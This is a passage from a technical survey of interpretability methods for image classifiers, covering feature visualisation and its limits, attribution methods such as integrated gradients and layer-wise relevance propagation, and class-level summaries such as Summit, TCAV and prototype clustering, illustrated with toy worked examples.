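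Another example is the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, for which the standard VITAL picture shows the whole object. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weights, which they normally use only for channels inside the network, the picture suggested that ResNet50 relied on the cap and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that is easy to understand and one that closely follows the model's reasoning.

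### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations almost at will with little change in its accuracy. Few networks will have been tampered with in this way, so the researchers also designed a test for ordinary ones. They assumed that a visualisation can explain how a network processes photographs only if the network processes the visualisation similarly. A good visualisation of a cat should therefore activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, in the middle of the network as well as at the end.

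They used Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2014, and visualised the units of its last layer. Each of these units stands for a known class, so there is no doubt about what the picture ought to show. For every layer they measured the correlation between the activations caused by two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class (*s*)
- two photographs of different classes (*d*)
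- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class (*v*)

The score for a layer is *(v − d) / (s − d)*. It is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, correlations of *s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.32 would give a score of 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the network, the actual score was close to zero. In these layers, photographs of cats had about as much in common with photographs of pizzas as with the visualisation of "cat". The score rose in the last third, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the network processes the visualisation like a photograph. The search had selected the picture for its effect on the last layer, and different processing in earlier layers can produce similar activations there. The researchers used rank correlation,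 but two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but they object that the mismatch extends to layers that earlier work described as detecting parts of objects. The test somewhat disadvantages visualisations, because photographs of one class often share a background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, and a picture of the object alone scores lower for omitting it. The test also covered only the final units of one network, so it does not show that every visualisation of every channel has the same fault. Passing the test would not prove a picture trustworthy either. VITAL, for example, should have an advantage because it is designed to match activations in intermediate layers.

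### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method based on maximisation can guarantee, even though better pictures might pass the test. They treat a unit as a function *f* from images to activations. A perfect visualisation supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values. They ask how well somebody could use this information to predict *f(x)* for a new image.

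One strategy is to always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. If activations run from 0 to 10, guessing 5 is never wrong by more than 5. The first theorem is that no strategy can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every unit and every method of prediction, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The second theorem is that no strategy can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether *f(x)* is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

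The difficulty already arises for a weighted sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Compare

*f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂* and *g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂*

*f* and *g* both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. The visualisation shows that both inputs raise the activation, but not how much each one matters.

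Full guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as constants and straight lines in a single input. The easier question can also be answered reliably if the analyst knows that activations change slowly enough as the image changes. Knowing that a function is a neural network, or even a trained one, is not enough.

These worst-case results show that a convincing picture is not enough evidence on its own. The picture of a typical trained unit may still be informative, since training may rarely produce the pairs that the proof relies on. The same reasoning applies to showing only the most activating photograph, whereas samples from the whole activation range provide values of *f* between the extremes.

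Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for exploring networks and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset samples, but warn that people can manipulate those samples too.

### Starting from a photograph, or sampling many

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds directly to the failed test. Its search starts from a real photograph *x₀* instead of noise, and maximises

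*a_k(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖*

where *h* is the list of activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. On Geirhos and colleagues' measure, the resulting images correlated with photographs of their class even more than the photographs did with each other. Starting from a photograph was not enough to achieve this. With *λ* = 0, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations.

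The method gives a different result for each photograph, so it can help explain individual mistakes. One network labelled a barber shop as a truck, and raising the "truck" score showed that the shop's wrinkled curtain resembled the side of a truck. But the search can also add features that were not in the photograph. Raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph produced school-bus features, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that class. The researchers therefore use a heatmap to hide changes in regions that did not contribute to the original activation. A high score on the path test does not rule out such added features.

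Zhou and colleagues generate many pictures for a feature instead of searching for the single picture that activates it most. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and at each step they push the picture towards a higher activation of the feature. The resulting pictures approximately follow the weighted distribution *q(x)* described earlier, but they don't have to come from a finite dataset.

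They tried this on 100 features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Four people and two AI models rated sets of pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a common concept, without knowing which method had made it. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, at similar levels of activation. The drawback is that the generator also adds content to the pictures. Görgün and colleagues object to image generators in general because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

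### Text labels

A person cannot study pictures of thousands of features, so *CLIP-Dissect* automatically names each feature with a word from a list. It uses CLIP, which converts both images and words into vectors, to score how well each word fits each image in a set. It then compares these scores with the feature's activations on the same images and chooses the word that best fits the images with high activations, after allowing for how well the word fits images in general.

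Because the comparison uses whole images, it tends to confuse what a feature detects with what usually appears alongside it. Suppose a feature responds to licence plates. Nearly every image that activates it also shows a car, which takes up far more of the picture. The label "car" may therefore fit these images better than "licence plate", and an explanation using that label would be wrong because the network had detected only the plate.

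Benou and Riklin Raviv correct for this by comparing words with image patches. They use a variant of CLIP that produces a vector for every position in the image, so each word has a map of where it fits. They label each feature with the word whose maps best match the feature's activation maps across the dataset. This favours "licence plate" over "car", because "car" also fits the doors and bonnet, where the feature is inactive.

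To test the naming separately from the quality of the features, the researchers took hand-drawn outlines of 40 kinds of object part and treated each set of outlines as a perfect feature. The methods had to choose from 51 names: the 40 parts and 11 broader categories. CLIP-Dissect named 15 parts correctly (37.5%) and the patch-level method 18 (45%). CLIP-Dissect gave 11 parts (27.5%) the name of the whole object, compared with 8 (20%) for the patch-level method. The improvement is in the expected direction but small, and more than half of the names were still wrong even though the features were perfect. In a survey of 32 people, covering 15 features on which the two methods disagreed, participants preferred the patch-level names overall.

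Both methods must choose a name from a fixed list, and some features may have no good name. A single word, like a row of top images, may also fit only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. The channel that responded to dogs and carpets might be described as 10 × "dog" + 2 × "carpet", which predicts an activation of 12 for a dog lying on a carpet. They judge such descriptions by how well they predict activations on new images, so a description that fits only the strongest activations scores lower because it predicts the weaker ones badly.

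## Which features did the network use on this sample?

Suppose a classifier computes its logit for "safe" from four features:

*s = 2 × dial + 1 × door + 3 × lettering + 0 × grey background*

Image A is a clear photograph of a safe. Image B shows a safe that is partly hidden, and the photographer has stamped a name across the picture. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives the contributions:

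| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Contribution in A | Activation in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lettering | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Grey background | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 3 | | 3.9 |

A list of the most active features would put the grey background first for both images, but the classifier uses it in neither. The contributions show that the classifier recognises A by its dial and door, while lettering supplies 3 of the 3.9 points for B. Without the lettering, B's logit would be 0.9. These numbers are invented, but Achtibat and colleagues found a similar situation in a version of VGG-16, where some channels respond to watermarks on photographs of safes.

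These contributions compare each feature with an activation of zero, but comparing it with its average activation would be equally sensible. If lettering averages 0.5 over the dataset, its absence from image A would then contribute 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, because A has less lettering than usual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods for dividing up a score and concludes that all of them depend on such a choice.

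### When the logit is not a weighted sum

A channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has no single weight for "safe", because three more layers lie between it and the logit. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, here the effect on the logit of a small increase in the feature. Gradient times activation uses it in place of the weight:

*r_k = a_k × ∂s_c/∂a_k*

In the toy classifier, the gradients equal the weights, so this formula reproduces the table. In a real network, one backward pass computes the gradients for all features, so the method takes little compute.

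However, a gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes in the current activations. Suppose the output is *f = min(z, 1)*, where *z* is a feature's activation. The output stops growing once *z* reaches 1, which is called saturation. At *z* = 2, the gradient is 0, so the feature gets a credit of 0, even though removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Classifiers naturally saturate, since a very clear dial is not much better evidence for a safe than a fairly clear one.

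Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an equivalent example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method follows a straight line from a baseline *a′* to the actual activations *a* and averages the gradient along the way:

*r_k = (a_k − a′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂s_c/∂a_k (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα*

With a baseline of 0, the line in the example runs from *z* = 0 to *z* = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

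Gradient times activation can also give a feature too much credit. If *f = max(z − 1, 0)* and *z* is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the credit is 1.1. Integrated gradients avoids this error and gives 0.1, because its contributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose a network's output requires both a dial and a door and equals *min(dial, door)*, where the dial's activation is 1 and the door's is 3. Integrated gradients credits the dial with 1 and the door with 0, because the dial is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, instead switch the features on one at a time and average each feature's effect on the output over every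 possible order. Whichever feature comes second produces the whole output, so each gets 0.5. Both methods satisfy completeness, since their credits add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example with unnamed variables, admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

Disagreements like this are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods assigned credit to inputs rather than to learned features, but the formulas are the same for both.

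### From pixels to hidden units

Integrated gradients was designed for pixels, where a black image is a common baseline. For learned features, the obvious baseline sets every feature to zero, but the points on the line between that baseline and the actual activations may be combinations that no image would produce.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoid this by fading in the image from black and letting the hidden units respond as they normally would. The contribution of a unit with activation *y*, which they call its conductance, is

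*∫₀¹ (∂s_c/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα*

At each stage of the fade, the formula multiplies the change in the unit by the effect of that change on the logit. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the total change in the logit. The half-faded photographs are also unusual inputs, so the problem remains, but in the pixels.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several ways of scoring filters on 100 photographs, using an early version of the Inception classifier. They switched off the ten filters that each method ranked highest, one at a time, and measured how far the logit fell. The fall had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone. As the researchers point out, switching off one filter at a time resembles what gradient times activation calculates, so the test favours that method over conductance. The more important result is that,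 among the ten most active filters, how active a filter was hardly predicted how far the logit fell without it.

### Sharing out the logit layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit backwards, one layer at a time, to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. "Relevance" here means contribution.

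Consider a unit *j* that adds up inputs *a_i* with weights *w_ij*. Input *i* supplies *z_ij = a_i w_ij* of the total *z_j*. If unit *j* has relevance *R_j*, the method gives input *i* the same fraction of the relevance as it supplied of the total:

*R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j*

An input that feeds several units receives a share of relevance from each, so *R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}*. The fractions *z_ij / z_j* add up to 1 for every unit, so total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, apart from any share that goes to the constants in the sums. Researchers call this conservation.

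To see the rule at work, add an earlier layer to the safe classifier, with detectors for circles, tick marks and straight edges:

*dial = 0.6 × circles + 0.4 × tick marks*

*door = 0.2 × circles + 0.8 × straight edges*

In image A, let all three detectors have activation 1, which gives the dial and door activations of 1 as before. The dial has relevance 2 and the door has relevance 1. The rule divides them as follows:

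| Earlier feature | Share through dial | Share through door | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Tick marks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Straight edges | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

It may look as though this avoids gradients, but in simple networks the basic rule gives exactly the same result as gradient times activation. Write *g_j* for the gradient of the logit with respect to unit *j*, and suppose that *R_j = a_j g_j*, as is true at the top of the network. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative totals with zero, has *a_j = z_j* whenever it is active. The two cancel:

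*R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) × a_j g_j = a_i × Σ_j w_ij g_j = a_i g_i*

The last step is the chain rule for gradients, summed over the active units. So if the equality holds in one layer, it holds in the layer below. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports this equivalence for networks with piecewise linear activation functions. The basic rule therefore also has the saturation problem. In the example with *min(z, 1)* at *z* = 2, it gives the feature a score of 0 and attributes the entire output to a constant inside the network.

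The basic rule is also unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and their fractions are 50 and −49. Practical versions therefore modify the rule, for instance by adding a small number to the denominator or by sharing relevance only among the positive inputs. They often use different rules in different layers, and the choice of rules affects the explanation.

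Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. This objection is serious if the question is how the output depends on the pixels. It matters less here, because the two networks may well use different features to produce the same outputs, and an explanation by learned features should show that difference.

### One score and one heatmap per feature

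Ordinary relevance propagation combines everything by the time it reaches the pixels. Circles end up with 1.4 in the example, and the final heatmap doesn't show that 1.2 of it came through the dial. Concept relevance propagation keeps the two apart. It runs the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero:

*R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_jk × R_j*

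Here *δ_jk* is 1 if unit *j* belongs to channel *k* and 0 otherwise. Choosing the dial leaves only the "share through dial" column of the table. Its total, 2, is the dial's contribution to the logit, and continuing the pass down to the pixels gives a heatmap for the dial alone. In a convolutional layer, a channel has one unit per position, so its score *r_k(x, c)* is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. One ordinary pass gives the scores for every channel in a layer, but each heatmap needs its own masked pass, so an analyst would usually compute heatmaps only for the highest-scoring channels.

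For the Northern Flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, but the method ranked a dotted texture on the torso as the most relevant feature. Two channels responded to dots. Other relevant channels were "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. "Red spot" was also the second most relevant feature in part of the tail, where there is another red stripe. None of these features is specific to the species (the "black eyes" channel also responds to cats and dogs, for example), so their combination identifies the bird.

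The masked pass can also stop at an earlier layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It then shows which features in that layer contributed to the later feature for this sample. VGG-16 has a channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch". For one photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, this channel's relevance came partly from channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobbly surfaces, and partly from channels for colourful feathers and threads. Other photographs can activate it through different earlier channels.

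### Why transformers need more care

The sharing rule assumes that a unit adds up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. In a self-attention step, the weights also depend on the image. If one token takes in another token's value of 4 with an attention weight of 0.5, the product is 2, and it's not obvious whether to credit the value or the weight. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of relevance propagation to transformers, gives half the credit to each.

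Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale each token to a standard size. Multiplying all of a token's numbers by the same factor before such a step barely changes the result, so the products of gradient and activation add up to almost zero. A method that uses plain gradients there loses almost all of the relevance, so AttnLRP has a special rule for this step too.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, tried to extend the existing rules to five newer vision transformers, which merge tokens or restrict attention to parts of the image. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the logit. The heatmaps didn't reveal the failure. They still highlighted the right object, because a map that adds up to zero can still have a brightest point. An analyst can easily detect the problem by comparing the sum of the contributions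 with the logit. The researchers' own method breaks these networks down into four basic operations, such as weighted sums and rearrangements, and gives each a rule that preserves the total relevance.

### A token's position is not always where its evidence lies

Even with correct rules, a transformer's features are hard to read because self-attention moves information between patches. A feature can be active in one patch because of something in another.

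In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an SAE feature from CLIP that they named "Despair". In one image, the feature activates most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but the evidence for it is a heap of spilled pills elsewhere. A display that cropped the most active patch would show the floor.

Their remedy is to explain the feature's activation in the same way as other methods explain a logit. For feature *k* and image *x*, the instance-specific effective receptive field assigns each patch *p* the amount *A(p | a_k, x)* that it contributed to the activation *a_k(x)*. The procedure, in its present form, goes by the name of CAFE:

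1. Run the image through the transformer and the SAE, and find the token where the feature is most active.
2. Treat that activation as the output to explain.
3. Pass it backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers to the image patches, using AttnLRP.
4. Display the patches with the highest scores.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, extend the idea to convolutional networks, using a different sharing rule. They treat all the channels at one position as a single vector. This vector is the sum of vectors from positions in the previous layer, and each of those positions gets a share that depends on how far its vector extends in the direction of the total. If the total is (3, 4) and two positions supplied (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. Repeating this layer by layer leads back to the pixels.

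In CLIP, the method can explain features that look incoherent when judged only by their most active patches. Feature 14 in layer 22 is active at seemingly arbitrary places. Its effective receptive fields cover three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers call it "Three". The method can also explain features of the class token, which has no position in the image. One of these features draws on green regions from across the picture.

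To estimate how common the problem is, Han and colleagues checked the first 100 SAE features of each layer for ones whose most active patches did not match their receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, all belonging to the class token. The proportion peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The researchers judged the cases by eye, so this figure is rough, but most features still seem to be active roughly where their evidence is.

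The main quantitative test starts with a blank image and inserts patches of the photograph one at a time, in order of importance. A good order should restore the feature's activation quickly. Across the layers, CAFE's order generally restored it faster than inserting the most active patches first. AttnLRP worked best for computing the importance scores, followed closely by integrated gradients. Han and colleagues report a modest improvement even for features that are active in the right place.

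The test supports the claim that these patches help produce the activation, although a mostly blank picture is an unusual input. It gives weaker support for a label like "Despair", which is an interpretation of a few images. The 2025 paper called the method "causal feature explanation". The 2026 paper renamed it "concept-anchored feature explanation" and describes the test more cautiously, as a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient.

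CAFE also differs from concept relevance propagation because it explains why a feature was active, not whether the feature affected the decision. For the safe classifier, it would produce a good map for the grey background even though the background contributes nothing to the logit.

Two features may respond to the same patches for different reasons, one to a texture and the other to its colour, so knowing where a feature responds may not show what it means. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken a feature in the patch tokens and use a decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image. The difference between the images shows what the feature stands for. To test this, they had a language model guess which of two new photographs activated a feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, adding the edited images to examples of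 high and low activation raised the model's accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The edits seem to help a little with fine distinctions, and less with ordinary objects.

The decoder works only on patch tokens, so for a feature of the class token the researchers first find the patch features that support it. They score patch feature *k* by

*σ_k = Σ_p | a_k(p) × (g_p · w_k) |*

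where *a_k(p)* is the feature's activation at patch *p*, *w_k* is its direction, and *g_p* is the gradient of the class-token feature with respect to the patch token. This is gradient times activation again, except that the absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The cost is that a patch feature can score highly by suppressing the class-token feature, so the score shows that it was involved but not in which direction.

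### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu?

All of these methods need an output to explain, and choosing a different output can change the answer completely. Suppose a photograph of a husky produces these contributions to two logits:

| Feature | To "husky" | To "shih-tzu" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit | 9 | 5 | 4 |

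Fur is the main reason the network answered "husky", but it is irrelevant to why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", where the main reason is the ears. An analyst can calculate this comparison with the same methods, either by subtracting the contributions for "shih-tzu" from those for "husky" or by applying gradient times activation or integrated gradients directly to the difference between the two logits. Both approaches give the same result.

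*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of question pointwise and the second contrastive. It adds that questions also differ in how broad a category they concern. "Why a dog?" calls for features that dogs share, while "why a husky and not some other dog?" calls for features that distinguish huskies from other dogs. A heatmap looks much the same whichever question it answers, so viewers can easily mistake which one that is.

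The researchers tested heatmaps for contrastive and group-level questions by masking the highlighted regions and recording how the probabilities of the competing classes changed. A method that combines integrated gradients from several layers did best on all four measures. Every method tested had been adapted to the question at hand, so the results do not show how much worse an ordinary pointwise map would have done on a contrastive question, which would be the most useful comparison.

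Achtibat and colleagues found four channels of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. The channels have similar activations on photographs of remote controls and laptops, but their relevance differs, so they are not redundant. On a remote control, the two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control" and a channel for keyboard layouts counts against it. On a laptop, the signs are nearly reversed. The fourth channel matters little for either class but a great deal for "typewriter keyboard".

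An analyst who explains the probability of a class instead of its logit can also introduce a contrast unintentionally. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) computed heatmaps by replacing small patches of an image with plausible alternatives and measuring the effect on an output. For a photograph of an elephant, AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for their logits looked alike, since the same characteristics identify all three, but the heatmaps for their probabilities looked quite different and showed that the network had used the ears to distinguish between them.

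The reason is that the softmax makes the classes compete. If each logit is a weighted sum of features, with *w_kc* as the weight of feature *k* for class *c*, then the gradient of the log probability is

*∂ log p_c / ∂a_k = w_kc − Σ_c′ p_c′ w_kc′*

The second term is the feature's average weight over all classes, with more likely classes counting more. A feature that supports all the likely classes equally therefore gets almost no credit.

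If "husky" and "shih-tzu" were the only classes, logits of 9 and 5 would give "husky" a probability of 98.2%. Gradient times activation on the log probability would then give fur 0, pointed ears 0.054 and blue eyes 0.018, which are the differences from the table multiplied by 0.018, the probability of "shih-tzu". The features rank in the same order as in the contrastive explanation, but the scores are tiny because the probability is saturated and can hardly rise any further. Explaining the difference between the logits gives the same ranking without the saturation.

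## Which features does the model rely on in general?

An explanation of one photograph of a safe may not apply to another. To find out which features the model relies on for the "safe" class in general, an analyst has to score the features on many photographs and combine the scores into a ranking. The top-ranked feature can change depending on which photographs the analyst includes, how they score a feature on each photograph, and how they summarise the scores.

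### One classifier, several rankings

Suppose the toy classifier for safes receives 100 photographs. Ninety are copies of image A, the clear photograph, where the dial contributes 2 and the door 1. Ten are copies of image B, the one with a name stamped across it, where lettering contributes 3, the door 0.5 and the dial 0.4. The dial's mean contribution is (90 × 2 + 10 × 0.4) / 100 = 1.84. The table compares this with other summaries:

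| Feature | Mean contribution | Largest contribution | Images where it contributes most | Images where it is most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 1.84 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Door | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering | 0.30 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Grey background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Counting which feature is most active ranks the grey background first, although the model doesn't use it. Ranking features by their mean contribution avoids this mistake, but it makes lettering look minor, at less than a tenth of the average logit of 3.09, even though lettering is the top contributor in every copy of B.

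The maximum ranks lettering first, but would do so even if only one photograph had a stamp. Adding images can raise a feature's maximum but never lower it, so one odd photograph can put a feature at the top. The frequency count shows that lettering dominates ten images, but gives the door a zero even though the door contributes to all 100. Separate means for groups A and B would show both patterns, but the analyst would first have to know that the groups exist.

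Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in a mean, unless the analyst averages their absolute values and gives up knowing the direction.

The choice of per-sample score matters as much as the choice of summary. If the analyst compares each feature with its average activation instead of with zero, every feature's mean contribution is exactly zero because the deviations cancel. The mean absolute contributions are 0.54 for lettering, 0.29 for the dial and 0.09 for the door, so lettering moves from third place to first. A baseline of zero shows what the logits consist of, while a baseline of the average shows what makes them differ between photographs. Lettering overtakes the dial when measured against the average because the dial hardly varies.

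The means also depend on the samples. If more than about 43% of the photographs had stamps, lettering would have a higher original mean than the dial. In a test set without stamps, lettering would contribute nothing, and no summary could reveal the shortcut.

*GRANITE* (2026) addresses the same kind of disagreement between methods that score input features. It attributes the disagreement to differences in how the methods handle feature distributions and interactions between features, and it repeatedly splits the data into regions where the methods agree more. Similarly, after splitting the toy photographs by whether they contain lettering, the mean, the maximum and the frequency count all give the same top feature within each group.

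### Summit: a graph for each class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, presented an early system for summarising whole classes. They applied it to Inception-V1 and the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. For each class, Summit produces a graph of channels and the connections between them:

1. Run all images of the class through the network and record each channel's highest activation on each image.
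2. In each layer, sort an image's values and select the strongest channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. Count how many images select each channel.
3. For each channel, find the five channels in the previous layer that influence it most on each image. Count how many images select each connection.
4. Join the channels of the network's nine main layers into one graph, using the counts from step 3 as the strengths of the connections.
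5. Score the channels with 100 iterations of personalised PageRank.
6. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring channels until they make up 7.5% of the layer's total score.

The 3% rule lets the number of selected channels vary by image. If a layer's values add up to 1,000 and the three strongest are 18, 11 and 9, the rule selects the first two, which add up to 29. A fixed number would select as many channels for an image with one dominant channel as for an image with many equally strong ones.

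Before negative totals are set to zero, a convolutional channel is a sum of maps, one for each channel in the previous layer. Step 3 takes the highest value in each map as the influence of the corresponding earlier channel.

PageRank ranks web pages by the links between them. A page's score is how often someone would visit it if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped to a new page. In the personalised version, the jumps are more likely to land on some pages than others. Summit applies this to channels, making a jump to a channel more likely the more images it was selected for in step 2. A channel can therefore score highly because many images activate it strongly, because it has strong connections to other such channels, or both.

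The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, had no fish or water features in its early layers but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scale detectors first appeared in a middle layer, and they covered only the body, not the eyes, face or fins. One intermediate feature responded to hands holding fish. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training images and found that most showed a person holding a tench. They then checked the graph for lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous, and found no people detectors.

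Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench class. Their graph shows only that these detectors are strongly active on tench photographs and feed into later channels that are also strongly active. The graph stops at the last convolutional block and groups the images by their labels, so it doesn't use the weights that turn features into class scores. Replacing those weights so that the network classified every tench as a typewriter would not change the graph. The lionfish comparison doesn't show that the network relies on people detectors either, because a person detector should be active when a photograph contains a person, whether or not the network's answer depends on that detector.

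The tench finding may well be true, since training reinforces features that help predict the label, and hands do. To confirm it, an analyst could switch off the hand features and measure the tench logit, or test the network on photographs of tench without people.

Comparing activations across channels is also questionable because the activations have no common scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. The channel's contributions would stay the same, but it would rise in Summit's ranking.

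Hohman and colleagues had a related problem with five channels that responded strongly to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, whatever the image showed. These channels therefore appeared important for many classes, so the researchers removed them and recomputed all the graphs. This works for channels that are obviously meaningless, but a detector for grey backgrounds would look sensible even if the model didn't use it. The researchers suggest that later versions could start from relevance scores instead of activations, which would address the problem more directly.

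### Testing a concept chosen in advance

An analyst who already suspects a particular concept can test for it without ranking all the features. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether "zebra" depends on stripes, for example, the analyst does the following:

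1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images. About 30 images from a search engine can be enough to define a concept.
2. Choose a layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, represents stripes.
3. For each zebra image *x*, compute *S(x) = g(x) · v*, where *g(x)* is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations. If *S(x)* is positive, a small step towards stripes would raise the logit.
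4. Report the share of zebra images for which *S(x)* is positive.

Any set of images produces some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. The researchers therefore train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction.

On two widely used classifiers, some results matched common sense, such as red mattering for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. A concept's direction can also pick up incidental features that its example images share. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO examples.

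In the toy classifier, the gradient is (2, 1, 3, 0) for every photograph. The dial, the door and lettering would therefore each get a TCAV score of 1, and the grey background would get 0. TCAV correctly excludes the background, which ranked first by activation count. But lettering gets the highest possible score even though 90 of the 100 photographs contain none, because TCAV measures how the logit would respond to more lettering, not how much lettering contributed.

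The score also doesn't show how large an effect is. A concept that would raise the logit slightly on every image scores 1, while one that would raise it a lot on only 60% of the images scores 0.6. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues note that a different summary could include the size of the effect.

TCAV is useful for testing a hypothesis, but the analyst has to have one. Few people would think of testing "tench" for fingers.

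### Several patterns within one class

The lettering in the toy example is easy to miss because one average has to describe two kinds of photograph. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, look for such groups automatically. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), first runs relevance propagation on every training image of a class. This gives each image a list *r* of contributions, one per channel. PCX then describes how these lists are distributed with a Gaussian mixture:

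*p(r) = Σ_i λ_i N(r; μ_i, Σ_i)*

Each component *i* of the mixture is a cloud of similar images. Its centre *μ_i*, called a prototype, is a typical pattern of feature use. The covariance matrix *Σ_i* describes the cloud's shape, and *λ_i* is the cloud's share of the class. Because a prototype is an average and may not match any real image exactly, PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image.

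With one component, the centre for the toy photographs would be (1.84, 0.95, 0.30, 0), a pattern that none of the 100 photographs follows. With two components, the centres would be (2, 1, 0, 0) with a share of 90% and (0.4, 0.5, 3, 0) with a share of 10%. The second prototype makes the shortcut obvious, even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

For the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant feature of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image. Some training images were far from this prototype, including a cluster of cats sitting in cartons, where cat features raised the carton score. With more prototypes per class, this cluster got its own prototype. Prototypes also exposed mistakes in the training data, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat" and buses labeled "passenger car".

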